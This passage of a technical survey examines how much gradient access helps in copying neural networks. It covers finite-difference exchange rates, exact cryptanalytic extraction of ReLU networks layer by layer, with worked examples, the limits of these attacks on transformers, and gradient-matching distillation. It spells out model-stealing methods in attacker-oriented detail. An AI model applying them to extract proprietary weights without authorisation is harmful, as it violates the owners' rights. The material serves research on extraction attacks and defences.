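Finite differences limit how many queries gradient access can save. Suppose a method copies a network with $q$ gradient queries. A copier without gradient access can run the same method by replacing each gradient query with $d+1$ output queries, for a total of $q(d+1)$. If answers are exact and inputs can vary continuously, gradient access therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of at most about $d+1$. Milli and colleagues use this substitution to convert their gradient-based method for recovering two-layer networks into one that needs only outputs. Their step is small enough that, with high probability, no estimate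 crosses a border between regions, so every estimated gradient is exact.

This limit holds for the bell curves if the inputs can be chosen. Two inputs placed very close together give the height and, nearly, the slope, which is enough to identify the curve closely. One gradient query replaces three values, more than $d+1 = 2$, because $K_{reg}$ requires the values to work wherever the inputs lie.

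Estimating gradients is often a poor use of output queries. The 3,073 queries for one image's gradient all go to nearly identical images, when the copier could have sent 3,073 different ones. Nor does the estimate contain anything that was not already in the outputs. *Enhancing finite-difference based derivative-free optimization methods with machine learning* (2025) makes this precise for Sobolev training on estimated gradients, as its curvature result covers a student that already matches every queried output. Such a student $S$ has the same finite differences as the teacher, and to second order these equal

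$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}+\frac h2\,\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The difference between the student's true slope and the estimated one is then only the second term, which depends only on the student. Training on the estimates reduces the student's curvature, which may help it generalise, but gives it no further information about the teacher.

### Measured exchange rates

Chemists can directly measure how many outputs a gradient is worth, because the forces on a molecule's atoms are the negative gradient of its energy. A molecule with $N$ atoms has one energy and $3N$ force components. Christensen and von Lilienfeld (2020), in *On the role of gradients for machine learning of molecular energies and forces*, trained kernel models, which predict by similarity to the training examples, on up to 1,000 arrangements of each of ten molecules. Adding forces reduced the average error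 in predicted energies about sevenfold for the same number of arrangements. When they plotted error against the total number of training values, counting each energy and each force component as one, the curves nearly coincided, so one force component was worth about one energy. For aspirin, which has 21 atoms and therefore 63 force components, training on forces cuts the number of quantum-chemical calculations by a factor of up to 63.

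On a standard two-variable test function, a gradient query was worth a little over two output queries instead of three. Gradients reduced the error by a factor of 7.2. The error of a model trained on values alone fell roughly as the number of points to the power $-2.45$, so the same reduction would take about 2.2 times as many points.

Gradients barely helped the model predict the energies of molecules it had never seen. Christensen and von Lilienfeld repeated the experiment with 1,595 different small molecules, each in a single arrangement, and the energy errors with and without forces differed by at most 3 per cent. Forces describe the shape of one molecule's energy surface but not its height relative to another molecule's, and most of the error came from these relative heights. For neural networks, too, the count $d+1$ does not show whether the gradients contain the information the student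 lacks, and Fisher and colleagues find settings where adding gradients makes predictions worse.

### Teachers with many outputs

A classifier with $d$ inputs and $k$ classes returns $k$ scores for each output query, so $d+1$ queries are enough to estimate the gradients of all $k$ scores. For 3,072 inputs and 100 classes, a copier can estimate the full Jacobian from 3,073 output queries. With gradient access, the same matrix takes 100 vector–Jacobian products, one per row. Each product is therefore worth about 31 output queries, compared with 3,073 when the teacher has a single output.

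Counting the numbers returned per query gives nearly the same figure. An output query returns 100 numbers, and one that also returns a vector–Jacobian product gives 3,172, about 32 times as many. In general, the factor is $1+d/k$ for a network with $d$ inputs and $k$ outputs. If a network has more outputs than inputs, estimating the full Jacobian by finite differences can take fewer queries than computing it row by row.

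A copier who wants only one row still needs 3,073 output queries to replace one gradient query. But the same queries also estimate the other 99 rows, and a fair comparison has to include the value of those estimates.

### Rounding

The limit of $d+1$ assumes exact answers. Real services round their outputs, and dividing by a small step magnifies the rounding error. If each output is off by at most $\epsilon$, and the function's second derivative along the step is at most $L$, then Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, bound the error in one estimated slope by approximately

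$$\frac{Lh}{2}+\frac{2\epsilon}{h}.$$

The first term comes from curvature and grows with the step. The second comes from rounding and shrinks with it. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$h=2\sqrt{\epsilon/L},\qquad \text{error}=2\sqrt{\epsilon L}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.0001$ and $L=1$, the best step is 0.02 and the error in each slope can be as large as 0.02, so outputs with four reliable decimals give slopes with fewer than two. Making the slopes ten times more accurate requires outputs a hundred times more precise. The copier also has to find $L$, or at least a suitable step. Shi and colleagues look for a suitable step with a short search that compares the outputs at $x$, $x+h$ and $x+4h$ with the known rounding error.

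Querying at both $x+he_i$ and $x-he_i$ cancels the effect of the second derivative, but takes $2d$ queries instead of $d+1$. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) gives the corresponding step as $\sqrt[3]{3\epsilon/M}$, where $M$ bounds the third derivative. With $M=1$ and the same rounding error, the step is 0.067 and the error is at most about 0.0022. Roughly doubling the number of queries therefore makes the estimate about nine times as accurate.

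How much an error of this size matters depends on the size of the slopes. For a ReLU network that returns logits, $L$ is zero inside a linear region, so only the rounding term remains and the copier can take as large a step as the region allows. In the toy network, a step of 0.5 from $(2,1)$ reduces the error bound to 0.0004, while the slopes are 3 and 1.

Probabilities are much harder to work with, because a confident classifier has very small slopes. When the winning class has a probability $p$ close to 1 in a two-class softmax, both the slope and the curvature are proportional to $p(1-p)$. Substituting them into the bound gives a relative error of about

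$$2\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{p(1-p)}} .$$

At $(2,1)$ the toy network gives "cat" a probability of 0.993, so with $\epsilon=0.0001$ the error can reach a quarter of the slope. At a probability of 0.9999 the error can reach twice the slope, which makes the estimate useless. A gradient query would return these small slopes directly, unless the service rounded them to zero too.

### Random noise

If the answers contain random noise, the advantage of gradients can grow with the accuracy the copier wants, so one gradient has no fixed worth in output queries. *Nonparametric Estimation via Partial Derivatives* (Dai, 2022) proves this for several classes of smooth functions. For a function of one variable with two derivatives in the appropriate sense, the best achievable squared error falls as $n^{-4/5}$ with $n$ noisy values, but as $n^{-1}$ with $n$ noisy values and $n$ noisy slopes. Ignoring constants,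 a squared error of $10^{-4}$ takes 100,000 points without slopes and 10,000 with them. At $10^{-8}$, the ratio rises from 10 to 100. Slopes help because a function is the integral of its slope, and integration averages out noise, whereas estimating a slope from noisy values amplifies it.

Dai tested the method on a simulation that prices stock options from three inputs. With full gradients, 343 points gave about the same error as 2,744 points without them, a factor of 8. Each point with a gradient supplies four numbers instead of one, so counting numbers would give a factor of 4. The estimates without gradients used a different method, which may explain part of the gap.

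*Gradient-free stochastic optimization of derivatives under strong convexity* (2026) analyses how many noisy output queries are needed to find a minimum, either of a function or of its first derivative, when only outputs are available. The best achievable error after $N$ queries falls as $N^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$ for the function and as $N^{-(\beta-1)/(\beta+1)}$ for its first derivative, where $\beta$ measures the function's smoothness. With $\beta=3$, an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 1,000 queries for the function and 10,000 for the derivative. A neural network normally gives the same output for the same input, so these results apply mainly where an owner adds noise to the outputs, for instance to defend against copying.

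### Labels, top scores and tokens

Many services don't return the full list of scores. If a 100-class service returns only the five highest probabilities, $k$ falls from 100 to 5 and the factor $1+d/k$ rises from about 32 to about 615. The copier can estimate a slope only for a class that is in the top five both before and after the step.

Finite differences require an output that varies continuously, so they fail when the network returns only labels. A small step usually leaves the label unchanged, which gives an estimated slope of zero. No number of label queries can reveal how steep the logits are, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles every logit gradient but leaves every label the same.

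A copier who sees only labels can still find the direction of a gradient. The copier starts with two inputs that have different labels and repeatedly halves the interval between them to locate the border between the two classes. Fourteen halvings narrow the interval to less than a ten-thousandth of its original length. If the border is nearly flat, $d$ well-placed points on it determine its orientation, and the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits is perpendicular to it. For $d = 3{,}072$ input dimensions, this takes roughly 43,000 queries and gives the direction only at the border.

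Language models usually restrict the input instead, because their text interfaces accept only tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model converts each token into a vector of numbers, and the output has a gradient with respect to that vector. But a user can't submit a vector slightly different from the one for "cat". They can only replace "cat" with another token, which changes the vector by a large step. They therefore can't substitute $d+1$ output queries for one gradient query, so the limit on what gradient access can save no longer applies.

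Suppose that a service accepts only the inputs 0 and 1. The functions $x$ and $x^2$ return the same outputs at both inputs, but $x$ has slope 1 at both, while $x^2$ has slope 0 at 0 and slope 2 at 1. A single gradient query at either input can therefore distinguish the functions, which no number of output queries can do. Someone who needs a copy only to answer those two inputs can still use either function.

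## How few gradient queries recover a network exactly?

Unlike language models, which accept only tokens, many models accept any list of numbers as input. An attacker who sees gradients as well as outputs can recover the simplest of these models exactly with very few queries, and needs only one for a linear model.

Logistic regression passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. It takes one gradient and one output:

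$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\langle w,x\rangle+b)}},\qquad \nabla f(x)=f(x)\,(1-f(x))\,w.$$

Suppose that at $(1,1)$ the service returns a probability of 0.8 and a gradient of $(0.32,\,-0.16)$. Dividing the gradient by $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ gives $w=(2,-1)$. The score at this input is $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.386$, and $\langle w,x\rangle=1$, so $b=0.386$. Milli and colleagues note that without gradients, recovering a model with 784 pixel inputs and no constant takes 784 output queries.

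### Crossing one border at a time

With hidden units, the gradient is no longer the same everywhere. Milli and colleagues give an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which they call two-layer networks. With $d$ inputs, $h$ hidden units and one output, the network is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}w_i\max(0,\langle a_i,x\rangle).$$

Each hidden unit is active on one side of the flat border $\langle a_i,x\rangle=0$. It adds $w_ia_i$ to the gradient on that side and nothing on the other. The borders separate the linear regions described in the first section, here called cells. The gradient is constant within each cell.

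Take two hidden units with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and output weights 2 and −1. When active, the first adds $(2,0)$ to the gradient and the second adds $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$, which makes four cells:

| First unit ($x_1>0$) | Second unit ($0.6x_1+0.8x_2>0$) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | (1.4, −0.8) |
| active | inactive | (2, 0) |
| inactive | active | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| inactive | inactive | (0, 0) |

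The attacker sees only the gradients and must work out the units from them. The algorithm picks a random line through the input space and looks for places where the gradient changes. Let the line be $(t,2)$, with $t$ running from −8 to 4. The gradient is $(0,0)$ at $t=-8$ and $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$ at the midpoint, $t=-2$, so at least one border lies between them. The gradient is also $(0,0)$ at the next three midpoints, −5, −3.5 and −2.75, so a border lies between −2.75 and −2.

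The attacker now subtracts the gradient at the left end from the one at the right end and gets $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$. Any unit in the same state at both ends cancels out, so the difference equals, up to sign, $w_ia_i$ for the one unit that switched.

The search then resumes from $t=-2$. The gradient is $(1.4,\,-0.8)$ at $t=1$ and $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$ at $t=-0.5$, and their difference is $(2,0)$, the other unit. If an interval contained two borders, the difference would mix two units, so in practice the attacker keeps halving the interval until it is very unlikely to contain more than one.

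### Finding the signs

The difference $(2,0)$ does not show on which side of its border the unit is active. The function $2\max(0,x_1)$ has gradient $(0,0)$ on the left of the border and $(2,0)$ on the right. The function $2\max(0,-x_1)$ has gradient $(-2,0)$ on the left and $(0,0)$ on the right. In both cases the gradient increases by $(2,0)$ from left to right. The two functions differ by the linear term $2x_1$, whose gradient is the same on both sides, so comparing gradients across the border cannot distinguish them.

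Milli and colleagues resolve this with ordinary output queries. Call the recovered vectors $z_1,\dots,z_h$ and include both versions of every unit, with unknown coefficients:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\Big(s_i\max(0,\langle z_i,x\rangle)+s_i'\max(0,-\langle z_i,x\rangle)\Big).$$

Each output gives one linear equation in the $2h$ unknowns. The attacker queries $h$ suitable points within one cell and the mirror image $-x$ of each. In the example, let $z_1=(2,0)$ and $z_2=(-0.6,\,-0.8)$. The outputs at $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ are −0.2 and 2, and both mirror images return 0. The equations are

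$$2s_1+2.2s_2'=-0.2,\quad 4s_1+2s_2'=2,\quad 2s_1'+2.2s_2=0,\quad 4s_1'+2s_2=0,$$

with the solution $s_1=1$, $s_2'=-1$ and $s_1'=s_2=0$. The recovered function is $\max(0,2x_1)-\max(0,\,0.6x_1+0.8x_2)$, which equals the original at every input.

The attacker could also have found the signs without these four queries. The gradient at $(1,2)$, which the search already returned, is $(1.4,\,-0.8)=z_1+z_2$, so both units must be active there.

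### What the proof assumes

The proof makes three assumptions about the vectors $a_i$. The first is that they have length 1, which doesn't limit the networks the proof covers, because any other length can be absorbed into the output weight.

No two units may have parallel directions, although two with the same direction are harmless because they act as one unit with the sum of their output weights. Two units with opposite directions share a border, and the gradient difference across it combines their contributions, so that difference alone can't separate them. For example, $3\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,-x_1)$ and $4\max(0,x_1)$ both produce a difference of $(4,0)$. The borders of nearly parallel units tend to cross the search line close together, so separating them takes more halvings. The theorem states the condition as $\langle a_i,a_j\rangle\le1-c$ for some $c>0$, but the proof requires $|\langle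 a_i,a_j\rangle|\le1-c$, which also excludes nearly opposite directions.

The most restrictive assumption is that the vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible if the network has more hidden units than inputs. For example, three units in two dimensions might have output weights of 1 and directions 120 degrees apart, so that $a_1+a_2+a_3=0$. Reversing all three directions leaves the function unchanged, so no query can reveal which version the owner has. This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants the function. The larger problem is that when the vectors are dependent, the $2h$ equations have many solutions, some of which match every queried output but are wrong in other cells.

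The hidden units also have no bias terms, so every border passes through the origin. Moving from $x$ to $-x$ therefore switches every unit, which the equations for the signs rely on.

### Counting the queries

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm recovers the function in $O(h\log(h/\delta))$ queries, each returning an output and a gradient. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs.

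The logarithm comes from the halvings. Let $t_i$ be the point where unit $i$'s border crosses the random line. Milli and colleagues show that

$$\Pr(|t_i-t_j|\le\epsilon)\le3^{4/3}\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{c}\Big)^{2/3},\qquad \Pr(|t_i|\ge l)\le\frac{2}{\pi l}.$$

The first inequality limits how often two borders are too close to separate, and the second limits how often a border lies beyond the end of the searched segment. There are fewer than $h^2$ pairs of borders. Allowing each kind of failure a probability of $\delta/2$ gives

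$$\epsilon=\frac{c}{9h^3}\Big(\frac{\delta}{2}\Big)^{3/2},\qquad l=\frac{4h}{\pi\delta}.$$

The ratio of the segment's length to the final interval therefore grows as $h^4$, so the number of halvings grows as $\log h$. The published proof has a sign error in its choice of $\epsilon$, but the corrected values used here give the same bound. For 100 hidden units, $c=0.1$ and a failure probability of 1 per cent, each unit takes about 53 halvings. All 100 units together take roughly 5,300 gradient queries, plus 200 outputs to determine the signs.

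No method could use many fewer queries, because the network has $dh+h$ parameters and each query returns $d+1$ numbers, so it takes about $h$ queries to receive as many numbers as there are parameters. The logarithmic factor comes from finding the borders. Someone who already knew where the borders crossed the line could query one gradient in each of the $h+1$ cells along it and compute all $h$ differences.

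An attacker without gradients needs on the order of $dh$ outputs, by the same count. Replacing every gradient in the algorithm with finite differences takes $O(dh\log(h/\delta))$ outputs, which is more than necessary. To find a border, the attacker needs only the slope along the search line, which takes two outputs, and needs full gradients only at the two ends of the final interval. For 100 hidden units and 784 inputs, this comes to about $100\times(2\times53+2\times785)\approx168{,}000$ output queries. Using gradients reduces this to 5,300 queries, a factor of about 32, which is far below the limit of $d+1=785$.

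### Deeper networks, from outputs alone

Most later work on exact recovery uses outputs, since few services return gradients. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat the network like a cipher whose weights are the secret key. They use estimated slopes to search for the same borders along random lines, then measure how much the slope in each input direction changes at each border. The ratios between these changes equal the ratios between the hidden unit's weights.

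After recovering the first layer, the attacker can compute its values for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. But a point on a second-layer border reveals only the weights from first-layer units that are active at that point, so the attacker collects several points on the same border and merges the partial results. For example, $(2,1,0,3)$ and $(4,2,10,0)$ have the same ratio in their first two entries, so they probably belong to the same unit. Halving the second and merging it with the first gives $(2,1,5,3)$.

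The main obstacle in this attack was finding the signs, which could take time exponential in the number of units. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023) reduced this to polynomial time in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, and applied their method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. However, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*, that experiment assumed the attacker had already recovered every weight up to sign. Complete attacks still failed beyond the third hidden layer.

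Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. First, borders from deeper layers can produce consistent results and be mistaken for units in the layer under attack. Second, the attacker can have too few equations. If only two units are active in one layer and three in the next, any change to the input reaches those three only through two numbers, so the attacker cannot determine all three of their outgoing weights. In the fourth layer of one network, only about 6 per cent of border points gave a unique solution. By combining the partial solutions from pairs of points, the researchers could use at least 90 per cent of them.

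With these changes they recovered most of two trained networks with eight hidden layers, from start to finish:

| Attack | Network | Output queries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 | 3.0 million | every weight within $1.4\times10^{-9}$ |
| Carlini and colleagues | 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 | 370,000 | every weight within $1.1\times10^{-12}$ |
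| Liu and colleagues | 784 inputs, eight hidden layers of 8 | 296 million | outputs within 0.003% on 75% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues | 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 8 | 933 million | outputs within 0.04% on 74% of inputs |

Deeper networks took more queries to attack, from about 30 per parameter for the first to about 44,000 for the third. The share of recovered weights is a poor measure of success, as the remaining quarter of the inputs also shows. In the third network, the attack recovered 99.7 per cent of the weights that can affect the output, but one missing weight alone affects the output on 11 per cent of inputs. When the layers had 16 units instead of 8, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

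Gradient access would remove only some of these difficulties. It would give more accurate slopes without the many outputs needed to estimate each one. There would still be too few equations, because the input gradient passes through the same two active units as the outputs.

Some attacks need only the network's predicted labels, not its raw outputs. The perpendicular to a boundary between two labels gives the direction of a logit gradient, and the boundary bends wherever a hidden unit switches. The perpendiculars on either side of a bend can therefore replace the two gradients in Milli and colleagues' method, though they don't give the gradients' lengths. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, copied trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units this way. The copies agreed with the originals on over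 98 per cent of 100,000 random noise inputs, but this test doesn't measure agreement on real images.

*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to PReLU units, which have a second, nonzero slope below the threshold. It also covers services that return only the top few scores. In both cases the number of queries stays polynomial.

### Numerical precision

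Most of these attacks assume that the network computes in 64-bit arithmetic. Even then, errors build up from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer grew to $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. They had to refine each layer's weights before moving to the next.

Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, tested what happens at lower precision, on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 units. Their method estimates the whole Jacobian on both sides of a border and subtracts. The difference always has the form $c\,r^\top$, where $r$ holds the weights into the unit that switched and $c$ holds its effect on each output. In the toy network from the first section, crossing the border of the second hidden unit gives

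$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row of the difference is a multiple of the same weight vector, so combining all the rows averages out some of the rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, this made the recovered direction 13 to 18 times more accurate than the direction recovered from one row.

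Once the attacker has found a border, this method takes 1,570 output queries per hidden unit, enough for two finite-difference Jacobians of 785 queries each. On trained networks, the largest error in a unit's weights and constant, scaled so that the weight vector has length 1, was typically about $10^{-10}$ in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.0008 in 32-bit. In 16-bit arithmetic the error was 0.22, and only about 1 per cent of the attempted border crossings were usable.

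Gradient queries would probably help most at low precision, although Abad and colleagues did not test them. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.008 apart, so a finite difference with a step of 0.1 can be off by 0.08. A backward pass avoids this rounding error, but the attacker still has to subtract one gradient from another, which loses accuracy when a single unit contributes little to the total.

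### The open question about depth

Milli and colleagues asked whether a ReLU network with $k$ layers of $h$ units could be learned from about $kh$ gradient queries, ignoring logarithmic factors and computing time. None of the later attacks comes with a proof of such a bound, and the question appears to be open for typical trained networks. Liu and colleagues cite an exact polynomial-time algorithm by Daniely and Granot for three-layer networks, but it uses output queries and does not establish how few gradient queries are needed.

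Some networks can't be recovered with only one query per hidden unit. A deep network with $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden layers of width $h$, where $h$ is much larger than $d$, has about $(k-1)h^2$ parameters, and each query returns only $d+1$ numbers. With 10 inputs and three layers of 100 units, there are about 21,000 parameters, so even a perfect method would need around 1,900 queries, compared with 300 at one per unit. The gap grows without limit as the layers get wider.

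The networks from the first section that return zero almost everywhere are a more serious obstacle. With one hidden layer, every border extends across the whole input space, so a random line almost always crosses it. In deeper networks, borders bend where they meet the borders of earlier layers, and can enclose a tiny region that a random line will very likely miss. Any general bound of this kind therefore needs assumptions that exclude such regions, much as Milli and colleagues' theorem assumes linear independence.

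### Why the method does not transfer to transformers

Every attack above needs cells in which the gradient is constant. Carlini and colleagues call this their only fundamental assumption and say that any activation that is not piecewise linear would prevent their attack. They also wrote that all state-of-the-art models used ReLU or its piecewise-linear variants, but most language models today use smooth activations.

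With a smooth activation $\rho$, the gradient of a network with one hidden layer is

$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}w_i\,\rho'(\langle a_i,x\rangle)\,a_i .$$

The factors $\rho'$ change continuously, so the gradient differs between the two ends of almost any interval, however short, and the difference mixes contributions from many units. But every gradient is a combination of the vectors $a_1,\dots,a_h$, so if $h$ is smaller than $d$, enough gradients identify exactly the space that these vectors span, though not the individual vectors.

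Replacing the smooth activations with ReLUs would not restore the cells. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, takes a weighted average whose weights depend on the input. Normalisation layers divide each vector by a measure of its size. Both make the output nonlinear in the input, even where no ReLU switches on or off. A transformer's feed-forward layers also typically have several times as many hidden units as inputs, which violates the linear independence assumption.

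Scale is a separate barrier to exact recovery. The largest network in the table has about 100,000 weights and a single hidden layer. Large language models have billions of weights in dozens of layers and usually run at 16-bit precision or lower. An attacker with access to such a model's gradients would have to train a student on them instead of solving for the weights.

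## How much does gradient matching help when the teacher cooperates?

Training a student on a teacher's gradients produces an approximate copy, and only experiments can show how good it is. In the simplest experiments the teacher is cooperative, meaning that the copier has its weights, can compute any gradient exactly and pays nothing per query. The results therefore show what gradients can add under good conditions.

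### Test functions and game-playing agents

Czarnecki and colleagues first used formulas in place of a teacher network. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units to reproduce seven two-variable functions used to test optimisation methods, from 20, 100 or 10,000 random points. Some networks learned from values alone and others from values and slopes. On six of the seven functions, adding slopes reduced the squared error on new points by orders of magnitude. The effect was strongest with few points but remained at 10,000, which is a lot of data for a function of two variables.

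The exception was Ackley's function, which Czarnecki and colleagues included to expose a possible weakness. It is a broad bowl covered in ripples, with about 100 bumps on a 10 × 10 square. The bowl rises by 12.6 from the centre to the corners and the ripples are only 2.4 high, so the function's values mostly reflect the bowl. Its slopes mostly reflect the ripples, which can be as steep as 6.5, compared with at most 2.8 for the bowl. A slope is also useful only close to the point where it was measured. For a ripple of the form $\cos(2\pi x)$, a tangent line can be wrong by 0.1 after a distance of 0.07, and 20 random points on this square are typically about 2 apart. The slopes therefore give the student almost no information about the function between the points. With enough points, Sobolev training did better on this function too.

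Czarnecki and colleagues then copied real networks, using the random-projection loss described earlier. The teachers were three agents that play the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The students had two convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) instead of the teachers' three, and about half as many units in each layer. The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of play, trained the students on part of the recording and tested them on frames from other episodes.

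In all three games, the students that matched gradients as well as probabilities agreed with the teacher more often on the best action, and their probabilities were closer to the teacher's. The difference was again largest with the least data. It was small in Pong, where the choice of action makes no difference while the ball is far away, so the teacher's probabilities are nearly equal most of the time. These results measure how closely the students copy the teacher, not how well they play.

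In a third experiment, which had plenty of data, Czarnecki and colleagues divided an image classifier into parts and trained the lower parts without waiting for the backward pass from above. At each division, a small predictor learned to estimate the classifier's loss, and the part below used the predictor's gradient in place of the true one. Training these predictors on true gradients as well as true losses raised the classifier's accuracy from 93.2 to 93.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the share of images whose correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses rose from 86.9 to 87.4 per cent.

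### Image classifiers

Srinivas and Fleuret measured the effect of gradients at six sizes of training set. They used CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. The teacher had nine layers, trained on all 500 images per class and classified 64.78 per cent of the test images correctly. The students had four layers and trained on subsets. All the students in this table also saw the correct labels, and the middle columns give test accuracy in per cent:

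| Images per class | Labels only | With outputs | With gradients | With both | Images needed without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.69 | 12.13 | 6.78 | 13.78 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 13.90 | 26.97 | 23.94 | 33.39 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 20.03 | 33.92 | 32.03 | 39.55 | 21 |
| 50 | 37.60 | 46.47 | 45.71 | 49.49 | 80 |
| 100 | 44.92 | 50.92 | 51.47 | 52.43 | 150 |
| 500 | 54.28 | 56.65 | 53.44 | 54.57 | 280 |

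The last column gives an estimate of how many images per class a student trained on labels and outputs would need to match the accuracy of one also trained on gradients. The estimates come from interpolating between the rows on a logarithmic scale. With 5 images per class, gradients raised accuracy from 26.97 to 33.39 per cent, close to the 33.92 per cent that the student without gradients reached with 10, so they cut the number of images needed by a factor of about two. The factor is similar at 10 images per class and falls to about 1.5 at 100. On the full training set, gradients lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Srinivas and Fleuret give one figure per setting without error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

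A factor of two is far below the 32 obtained by counting the numbers each query returns, as in the section on exchange rates. With 5 images per class, matching the teacher's 100 scores alone even gave higher accuracy than matching its 3,072 slopes alone, 26.97 per cent against 23.94.

Srinivas and Fleuret describe a larger reduction in the data needed. With 100 images per class, one fifth of the full set, their best student reached 52.43 per cent accuracy, close to the 54.28 per cent of a student trained on the full set with labels alone. Ordinary distillation on the same reduced set already reached 50.92 per cent. Gradient matching therefore accounts for 1.5 of the 7.5 points that the best student gained over training on those images with labels alone.

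Someone copying a network may not have correct labels. Without them, matching gradients raised accuracy from 28.56 to 33.31 per cent with 5 images per class, made no difference with 100, and reduced accuracy from 56.59 to 51.33 per cent with 500.

The gains were smaller when the student had to learn a different task from the teacher's. Srinivas and Fleuret used a 34-layer ImageNet classifier to help a nine-layer student recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene in the MIT Scenes dataset. Matching the inner-layer gradients described earlier as well as the teacher's outputs raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points, for example from 27.13 to 28.25 per cent with 10 images per class. Their best student with that many images also matched maps of where the teacher's inner layers were most active, and reached 29.25 per cent. The same nine-layer network reached 43.81 per cent when it started from weights already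 trained on ImageNet, so matching gradients provided only a small part of the benefit of pre-training.

### Copying robustness

A copier may want a student that is accurate on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. Adversarial examples are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates such images at every step and trains the network on them, which is slow. Input gradients show which small changes affect a network most, so a student might become robust by matching the gradients of a robust teacher.

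Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, tried this using only unaltered training images. They matched the gradients of the two networks' classification losses, which show how each pixel affects the error. Their objective includes the squared difference between the gradients and a term from a discriminator, an extra network trained to tell the teacher's gradients from the student's. The student is trained to make the two indistinguishable.

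On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier labelled 95 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but none after an attack that adjusted the pixels in 20 small steps. A student that matched a robust teacher's gradients scored 88.7 per cent on unaltered images and 45.1 per cent under attack. Adversarial training scored almost the same, 87.3 and 45.9 per cent, but took 815 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 347 for the student.

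Chan and colleagues also report a less convincing result, from a teacher trained to recognise handwritten digits. When they adapted only its last layer to CIFAR-10, the teacher labelled 0.12 per cent of attacked images correctly, yet the student that matched the digit network's gradients scored 43.5 per cent. The student can hardly have copied that robustness from the teacher's behaviour on these images. Its score was also falling quickly as the attacks grew longer, from 63.6 per cent at 5 steps to 43.5 at 20, where the test ended. Another student, tested with longer attacks, fell from 32.4 per cent at 20 steps to 18.7 at 100.

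Plain gradient matching did little by itself. On CIFAR-100, a student trained with only the squared difference scored 3.9 per cent under attack, compared with 16.0 with only the discriminator and 21.7 with both.

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, found a way to match slopes without computing the teacher's gradients. Their students do train on adversarial examples. For each image $x$ and adversarial change $\delta$, the student also learns to match the difference between the teacher's outputs at $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$. This is a two-sided finite difference along $\delta$, so for a smooth network

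$$F(x+\delta)-F(x-\delta)=2J_F\,\delta+O(\|\delta\|^3).$$

In the toy network from the first section, with $x=(2,1)$ and $\delta=(0.1,\,-0.1)$, the outputs at $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$ are $(7.2,\,1.8)$ and $(6.8,\,2.2)$. Their difference, $(0.4,\,-0.4)$, is exactly $2J\delta$. The student therefore matches the slope of every output along one direction, which changes as training continues.

The approximation works well because robust networks are nearly linear over such short distances. For changes of the usual size, the nonlinear part made up only 1.2 to 1.6 per cent of the teachers' outputs. Lee and colleagues compared the method with direct gradient matching on CIFAR-100, adding each to the same existing distillation method. The accuracy under attack is for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

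| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Distance between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 61.51% | 24.77% | 0.142 |
| With direct matching, most robust setting | 61.05% | 25.33% | 0.132 |
| With direct matching, heavily weighted | 51.30% | 22.85% | 0.104 |
| With output differences | 61.62% | 28.79% | 0.101 |

Matching gradients directly barely improved robustness at any of the 13 loss weights tried. A heavy weight brought the student's gradients closer to the teacher's but reduced accuracy by ten points. Matching output differences brought the gradients slightly closer than that, without the ten-point loss in accuracy.

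Adding output differences to the strongest existing method raised its accuracy under attack from 28.06 to 30.32 per cent. That method uses the teacher's gradients to choose $\delta$. When Lee and colleagues chose $\delta$ from the student's gradients instead, so that the teacher supplied only outputs, accuracy was still 29.34 per cent and training took less than a third of the time. Access to the teacher's gradients therefore added about one percentage point.

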